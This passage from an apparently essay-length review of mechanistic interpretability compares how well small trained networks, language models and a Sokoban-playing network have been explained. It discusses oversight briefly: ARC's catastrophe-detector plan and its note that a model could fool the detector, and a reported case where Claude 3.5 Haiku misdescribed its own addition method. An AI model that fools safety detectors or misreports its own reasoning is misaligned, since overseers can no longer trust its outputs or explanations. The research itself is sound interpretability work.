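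Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) asked in *Beyond Neural Collapse* why the numbers end up on a circle. A general theory of classifiers predicts that a network will spread its possible answers as far apart as it can, which takes 96 dimensions for 97 answers, but the network they trained to add modulo 97 used only two. They calculate that the 96-dimensional arrangement improves the loss by at most a fixed amount, however many answers there are, while the circle reduces the size of the weights by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. The circle is therefore the better solution overall when weight decay is strong enough. Part of their argument assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane, and they describe a single circle, while the modular-addition transformer uses five.

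Nobody seems to have derived the weights of a network that finds the second-largest number in this way. General progress in theory may not help much either, because in a network of only 16 neurons the peculiarities of one neuron can matter a great deal. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a mathematical theory of training to emerge, but one that mainly predicts coarse averages and breaks down in many small or handcrafted cases.

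Even a strong symmetry in a task does not determine how every trained network will perform it. The best explanation of the networks that compose permutations of five objects gave a strong guarantee of accuracy for only 45% of them, although all had the same task and design. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found similar variety in 30 recurrent networks that read 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest group of hidden units that could perform the task had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In ten networks, the size of this group changed during training while the accuracy stayed the same.

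### The cases side by side

The table lists the main trained networks in order of size. The last column gives the strictest standard that an explanation of each network has met.

| Parameters | Task | Architecture | Possible inputs | Accuracy | Strictest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Second-largest of two | Recurrent | Unlimited | 99.99% | Full understanding by surprise accounting |
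| 32 | Second-largest of three | Recurrent | Unlimited | 98.5% | Estimate about as good as sampling, and probably full understanding |
| 432 | Second-largest of ten | Recurrent | Unlimited | 95.3% | None |
| 8,320 | Largest of four | Attention only | 16.8 million | 99.92% | Compact proof |
| About 142,000 | Permutations of five objects | One hidden layer | 14,400 | Nearly 100% | Compact proof, for 45% of the networks |
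| About 226,000 | Multiplication modulo 113 | One-layer transformer | 12,544 | 100% | Algorithm read from the weights, without ablation |
| 226,688 | Addition modulo 113 | One-layer transformer | 12,769 | Nearly 100% | Algorithm backed by ablation |
| Over 260,000 | Casper's secret rule | One-layer transformer | 12,769 | 98.6% | Mechanism backed by ablation, but rule not recovered |

Size isn't all that matters, because the standards don't get steadily looser down the table. There is a gap at 432 parameters, yet researchers have at least partly explained larger networks. Those larger networks all take whole numbers or other symbols as input and process them in a single layer, so the table can't show whether the gap is due to the task, the depth or the type of input.

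### A designed network as a control

A network that was designed rather than trained shows how much of the difficulty comes from training. The trading firm Jane Street published one with all its weights and challenged people to find out what it does. The network reads a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input. It has about 2,500 linear layers, and a solver who treated each neuron as a node started with roughly 2 million nodes.

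The solver, a university student named Alex, saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so nobody had trained this network. The last two layers check whether 16 values match 16 stored ones. For a value v and a stored value s, they compute:

ReLU(v − s − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − s) + ReLU(v − s + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals s and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so only a complete match gives an output of 1.

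The rest of the network was much harder to read. Alex merged neurons that only passed values along, which reduced 2 million nodes to 75,000, but automatic solvers still could not find an input that gave a match. He noticed that the pattern of layer widths repeats 32 times and guessed that the network was computing a hash function, which turns a text into a code that is hard to reverse. He compared the network's activations with the outputs of common hash functions and found that it was MD5. The matching text was two English words, which he eventually found by trying pairs from a large enough word list.

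Alex also matched the network's neurons to the variables in MD5. In doing so, he traced a bug that affects texts longer than 32 characters to the first seven layers. The designers hadn't known about the bug. By the usual standards, his account of the network is a very good explanation, and the network is far larger than any of the trained networks in the table.

Neither the network's size nor its complicated task prevented this success. The design helped a lot, since the weights were whole numbers and the same block of computation repeated many times. But tracing the weights alone had failed for days, and the breakthrough came from recognising a known algorithm. A known algorithm is useful when the network actually runs it, which a designer can ensure but training does not.

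ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers is a closer control because it does the same task as the 432-parameter network. It has more parameters and is more accurate, and its makers know what all 22 neurons do. A recurrent network can therefore do this task in a way that people understand, but nobody fully understands the solution that training found with 16 neurons.

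### The four claims

The weakest claim is that having few parameters is enough. The 432-parameter network resists explanation, so it is a counterexample unless the limit is below 432. It is also small when measured by computation, which could be a better measure because the network reuses its weights. It does 2,880 multiplications per list, about one-fiftieth of the more than 145,000 that the modular-addition network does per pair in its hidden layer and output matrix alone. A better defence of the claim is that the 432-parameter network may be unexplained only because few people have worked on it.

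No example can definitively refute the claim that a network must have few parameters to be fully understood, because its defenders can always raise the limit. The limit must be above 227,000 to allow for the modular-addition network, and above 1.2 million if the partial explanation of Stander and colleagues' networks for permutations of six objects counts. In support of the claim, nobody has fully explained a trained network anywhere near the size of a modern language model. In the networks that have been explained, many neurons do the same job with different phases or positions, so a short description covers all of them. A claim about the length of the shortest good explanation, rather than the number of parameters, is therefore more plausible.

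A simple task is not enough to make a network understandable if "simple" means short to state or solvable by a known algorithm. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers is a counterexample under both definitions. The best defence of the idea that simple tasks are enough is to require a symmetry that relates all the inputs and that the network can share. This excludes the second-largest task, but the permutation task meets the requirement, and the best explanation still gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of the networks trained on it. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that training often finds a solution researchers can explain when the task has this kind of symmetry.

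Casper's transformer is the best counterexample to the claim that a simple task is necessary. Its rule has no apparent symmetry, yet Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained most of what the network does. However, the network was 98.6% accurate, and it had arguably learned a simpler approximation of the rule, which is what they explained. If so, the simplicity of the learned solution matters, and the task is only a rough guide to that. The claim may well hold for full accounts, since no one has yet fully explained a network that does something people find hard.

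### Other differences between the cases

Recurrence and the type of input are the hardest differences to separate from the task. Neither recurrence nor unlimited inputs makes a network unreadable by itself, since ARC explained two recurrent networks with unlimited inputs. A long list doesn't by itself prevent a good estimate either. Wu's estimator works for attention networks that find the largest of ten different whole numbers from 1 to 64, and there are more than 10^17 such lists, too many to check. These networks differ from ARC's in having attention, whole-number inputs and an easier task, and any of these could have made the estimate possible.

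The 432-parameter network's mistakes make it harder to explain by ARC's standard. A perfect algorithm would be a good summary of a network that is almost always right, but it would not account for this network's errors on 4.7% of lists. The network would still not meet a looser standard that ignored those errors. The difference in effort is a more serious problem, because far more people have worked on modular addition than on the 432-parameter network.

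The choice of tasks may bias the comparison. Casper argues that researchers tend to pick tasks on which their methods will work. Fourier transforms suit modular addition and representation theory suits permutations, and mathematicians had developed both tools long before neural networks existed. Symmetric tasks may therefore look understandable partly because the mathematics for describing them already existed. Networks trained on multiplication, for example, looked disordered until someone used the appropriate transform.

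Casper's challenges were meant to avoid this bias, because the people who solved them had not chosen the tasks. The other challenge was an image classifier. Its rule gives the label 1 to pictures that are very similar to or very different from one particular picture, and 0 to those in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered this rule and showed that the network has detectors for both kinds of picture. One full success and one partial success suggest that selection doesn't explain everything. But two networks are a very small sample, and Casper had given a hint by publishing the picture.

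### An experiment to separate size from task

A fairer experiment would train the same kind of network on two tasks with the same inputs and vary only the width. The inputs could be lists of five numbers from 0 to 12, presented as symbols. One task would be adding the numbers modulo 13, and the other would be finding the second-largest number, counting repeats, so that 9, 9, 4, 2, 0 gives 9. Both tasks have 371,293 possible lists and 13 possible answers, and both can be stated in one sentence. A recurrent network with d neurons and no bias terms would have d² + 26d parameters, which is 272 for 8 neurons and 72,192 for 256.

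Each combination of task and width would need at least 20 networks with different random starting weights, since the permutation networks varied so much. Researchers should compare networks of similar accuracy and judge every explanation by the same standard, such as how well it estimates the network's accuracy compared with sampling. They should also put the same amount of work into explaining each network, which they could do by using AI agents with fixed computing budgets. Repeating the experiment with attention networks would show how much recurrence matters.

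If a network's size determines how well it can be explained, the explanations should get worse as the networks get wider, by about the same amount on both tasks. If the task determines it, the addition networks should be easier to explain at every width. The quality of the explanations might also vary as much among networks with the same task and width as it does between the two tasks. In that case, how understandable a network is would depend largely on its random starting weights.

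## What the small cases imply for large models

Language models have billions of parameters and learn arithmetic only as a by-product of learning to predict text, yet some of what researchers found in the modular-addition network also appears in them. In 2024, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reported that language models use waves to add numbers. Their hidden layers mainly use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while their attention layers mainly use fast waves to determine details such as whether the answer is even or odd.

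### Addition in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines three models with six to eight billion parameters. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models place each number on a straight line and on four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point goes around a circle once when the number rises by that circle's period.

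For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to fifteen tenths, the same position as five tenths, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 95 hundredths of a turn. That position alone could identify the answer, but 94 and 95 are less than 4 degrees apart on this circle and easy to confuse. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

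Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the positions of the two numbers to the end of the prompt. The hidden layers from 14 to 18 turn these into the position of the sum, and later ones turn that into an answer. To test this account, they ran the model on one sum, replaced some of its internal values with those from another, and measured how far the logits moved towards the other answer. Replacing the values for one number with nine coordinates (one for the line and two for each circle) had 86% of the effect of using the real values, compared with 37% for a polynomial with nine terms.

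Other tests measured how much of the model takes part:

- Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect.
- Eleven of the 28 hidden layers account for about 95% of the hidden layers' combined effect.
- With 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts.
- Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance.

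This is a good approximate account, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the hidden layers combine two positions into one. The first account of modular addition also left that step unexplained. They call the method the clock algorithm, but their evidence might fit something like the pizza algorithm about as well. The circles also don't hold everything GPT-J uses about a number. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, a generic summary of the activations worked better than the line and circles.

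Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described addition differently in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable substitute for the hidden layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influence one another on particular prompts. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another path contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5, and the two paths together give 95.

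The two descriptions may be compatible. A wave with period 10 and a memorised table of last digits both depend only on the numbers' last digits, and a rough estimate of the sum could come from the line or the wave with the longest period. But the studies looked at different models, which may add in different ways.

### Months, weekdays and a circle that goes unused

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", which are problems in addition modulo 12. The model adds 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It turns 14 into February only in later layers. Llama represents the months on a circle, so someone who knew the modular-addition network would have expected it to add by moving around that circle.

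When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant internal values from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. They did the same with month questions that the model gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of these cases, the model gave the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

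Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron's activity repeats with a single period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without those two the model more often gives an answer next to the correct one.

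Llama's neurons also have an advantage over those in the modular-addition network, because each one computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting point from one sum and the number of steps from the other. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts the total back into a month, and they don't assume that other models use the same mechanism.

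Other results give further reason for caution in assuming that different models use the same algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch, whether waves appear depends on how the models split numbers into pieces. If each number is a single piece, training can find several solutions, and which one it finds depends on the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights. Where waves do occur, they seem to matter. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Štefánik and colleagues, who found waves in several families of language models and could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer followed them.

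The main things that have carried over from the small networks to large models are a way of representing numbers and a tool for finding it. The circle of months shows why these aren't enough to identify an algorithm, since Feucht and colleagues could rule out the obvious guess only by intervening in the model.

### A network that plans its moves

Addition is easy for people, and the puzzle game Sokoban is a harder test. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error from 900,000 levels with four boxes each. Its published dimensions imply about 1.2 million parameters, roughly five times as many as the modular-addition network. About 800,000 of them are in the final step,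 which selects a move. A formula with 135 parameters predicts that move 78% of the time.

The network runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid of activations with one value for each square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the 96 channels store the network's plan. A high activation in a "right" channel at some square means a box will move right when it reaches that square. Some channels hold moves for later, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

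To test these labels, the researchers erased the channels' memory of earlier steps. Erasing it in the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers also changed the plan directly by editing the channels for box movements. In 86% of cases, this made the network switch to a move the researchers had chosen.

Programs that plan usually need a transition model, which specifies what each move does to the position. In this network, the transition model consists of small grids of weights, and the network applies the same grids at every square. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. One set of weights extends a "right" path forwards from the box, and another extends one backwards from the target, until the two paths meet. If column 4 has a wall, the network puts a negative value there.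 The weights that extend paths backwards then spread the negative value towards the box and erase the path, so a route around the wall can replace it.

Planning programs also need a value function to score plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the plan channels play a similar role. At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, so only the path with the strongest activation stays active. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active.

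Under this explanation, small weights extend the paths, so making them larger should help the network hold longer paths together. Multiplying them by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks.

They still call their reverse-engineering partial. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the memory of the channels outside the plan did some damage. Even for the channels that track box movements, a simple formula based on the board and the future moves correlated only 66% with the real activations. They also mostly set aside one part of the network's memory, although fixing it at its average reduced performance by 21%. Nobody has used the account to estimate how often the network solves a level.

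This case weakens the idea that recurrence makes ARC's 432-parameter network hard to explain. The Sokoban network is also recurrent and about 2,700 times larger, yet researchers understand it much better in outline. This is probably because it applies the same weights at every square, so a researcher who understands them at one square understands them nearly everywhere. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a smaller, related network also makes plans, using one recurrent layer that runs once per move. Its plans are shorter, and it plays worse.

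### Whether full understanding has to start small

ARC thinks that fully understanding networks with a few hundred parameters will have to become easy before anyone can fully understand models with billions. It wants full understanding for a safety plan in which a detector built from other AI systems labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. A search procedure looks for the inputs most likely to lead to a catastrophe, and training adjusts the model to avoid causing one. The search and the training both need an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and random sampling is far too slow to provide it if they are rare.

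ARC hopes that an algorithm could build an explanation of a model as it trains, using about as much computation as the training itself. Doubling the computation would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. ARC acknowledges that a model could also fool the detector, which is a separate problem.

There is a good argument for ARC's order of work if the goal is a full explanation. A large model may contain small parts as tangled as the 432-parameter network, and a full explanation would have to cover them. But averages over many neurons can make a wide network easier to describe than a narrow one, so researchers could develop a coarse theory of large models before they have explained every tiny network.

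Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, argued in 2025 for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. On this view, partial understanding can be enough to make AI safer, so researchers should start from practical problems and judge their methods by whether they help solve them. This is a change of emphasis for Nanda, who also led the work on the modular-addition network.

Partial understanding can be useful. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They had traced its computation and found a different method, so the model's account of its own reasoning was wrong. They discovered this without completely explaining the model, or even how it adds.

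Partial understanding is much less useful for showing that a model has no dangerous behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A mechanism that becomes active once in a million prompts could easily be among the mechanisms they miss. The pragmatic approach seems clearly better for finding particular problems, because it already works on large models. Ruling problems out probably requires something closer to ARC's standard and, judging by the small networks, researchers are a long way from meeting it.

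### Opacity from training and opacity from scale

Some writers on AI risk argue that training itself makes networks opaque, whatever their size. Anthropic's 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* partly supports this view. It explains that people don't program language models directly and that the models learn their own strategies during training, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers." But the same passage mentions the billions of computations behind every word, so it doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of scale.

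The small networks let us partly separate the effects of size and training. ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers is readable although it is larger than the trained one, so training must be part of the problem. But the ten-parameter, modular-addition and Sokoban networks were also trained, and researchers explained much or nearly all of how they work, so training alone does not make a network opaque.

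The argument is easier to defend if it claims only that training doesn't guarantee a readable solution. Programmers usually divide a program into parts that people can follow, but ordinary training rewards only good answers and perhaps small weights. If that is the problem, different training could help, and the weight-sparse language models are evidence that it can.

Simon and colleagues argue that the central obstacle to a theory of how networks learn is complexity rather than opacity. Researchers can record every weight, activation and training example, but so many parts interact that the process is still hard to explain. They also note that people found today's training methods largely by trial and error. The distinction between complexity and opacity applies to finished networks too. Every number in the 432-parameter network is available, but that has not been enough to understand how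 it works.

### Many mechanisms at once

A third argument is that large models do many tasks, so an explanation has to grow with the number of mechanisms, even if each one is simple. The modular-addition network only adds, while a language model can add, translate, write code and recall facts about people. Understanding how it adds reveals little about how it does the other tasks.

Anthropic's substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. At one minute each, a person would need about 250 years of full-time work to label them all. That estimate leaves out the connections between features and whatever the substitute fails to capture.

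The best reply is that models reuse their mechanisms. The 28 neurons in Llama that add plain numbers also add months. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to supply the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. An explanation of one mechanism can therefore cover many tasks, and the number of mechanisms may grow more slowly than the number of tasks.

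When a model reuses mechanisms, researchers also have to explain when each one operates and what happens to its result. For the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9 and also pass 9 to the multiplication. Other features detect that the calculation isn't finished and help the model answer 27. Researchers still don't know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition. If any two mechanisms could affect each other, researchers would have about 500,000 pairs to check among 1,000 mechanisms.

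Taufeeque and colleagues note that language models are more complex than their Sokoban network, but the algorithms that researchers have explained in them are mostly simpler. They name the work by Lindsey and colleagues as a possible exception, because its many small explanations would together be larger than their own explanation of the Sokoban network. But each of those small explanations holds only for its own prompt, while an explanation based on weights applies to every input. Nobody has yet shown that many prompt-specific explanations together explain a whole model.

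If this argument is right, more parameters make a model harder to understand by giving it room for more mechanisms, without making each mechanism harder to understand. The main obstacle to understanding large models may then be the amount of work, which is a reason to ask whether AI systems could do it.

### AI systems as reverse engineers

Some AI systems can already do useful things with another network's weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises a report by Takehi and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model named the game that a small network had learned to play, and it repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of the weights. It also raised a 0.8-billion-parameter language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. But it could not tell which of two language models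 was sycophantic until it could inspect their attention patterns as well as their weights.

Ahmed tested whether this kind of reading depends on following a network's computation. In November 2026, Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, as plain text rounded to three decimal places. The classifiers had about 125,000 parameters each and were trained on five different sets of images. Without running code or the networks, Claude had to work out what kind of images each network had trained on and, in some trials, what each output meant.

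Claude found real patterns in the weights. It estimated that one network had stopped training after about three updates, and the actual number was three. Given two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of vehicle and animal pictures, it named the collection both times, with stated confidence of 90% and 92%. It also noticed that the final weights divide the ten outputs into a group of four, which are the vehicles, and a group of six, which are the animals.

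Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs without changing what the network computes. Claude still found the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, because it named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order. With the weights scrambled so that the network no longer worked, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence. It also guessed CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. For a network trained on satellite images, it labelled one output "frog" based on a feature that responds most strongly to trees.

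Ahmed concludes that Claude combined accurate local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets, and found no sign that it traced the computation through the middle layers. The evidence comes from one AI model and one type of network, mostly in single runs. Identifying a network's training images is also a narrower task than reverse-engineering its algorithm. The researchers who explained modular addition had tools that Claude lacked, and an AI agent with the same tools would probably do much better.

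Tools made a large difference in Weight Oracles, another project that Ahmed describes. Its researchers trained language models to read weights and let them pass some calculations to ordinary code. The resulting systems simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. This still falls short of explaining the transformers, since anyone with a computer can reproduce a network's outputs by running it.

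If AI systems begin to produce many explanations, people will need ways to check them. Ahmed's reordering test is one example, because it caught an answer that sounded right for the wrong reason. Compact proofs would be better where they are possible, and researchers can also compare a mechanistic estimate with the results of running the network. But these numerical checks apply mainly to claims about a network's accuracy or average output, and would not show whether the label "frog" was correct.
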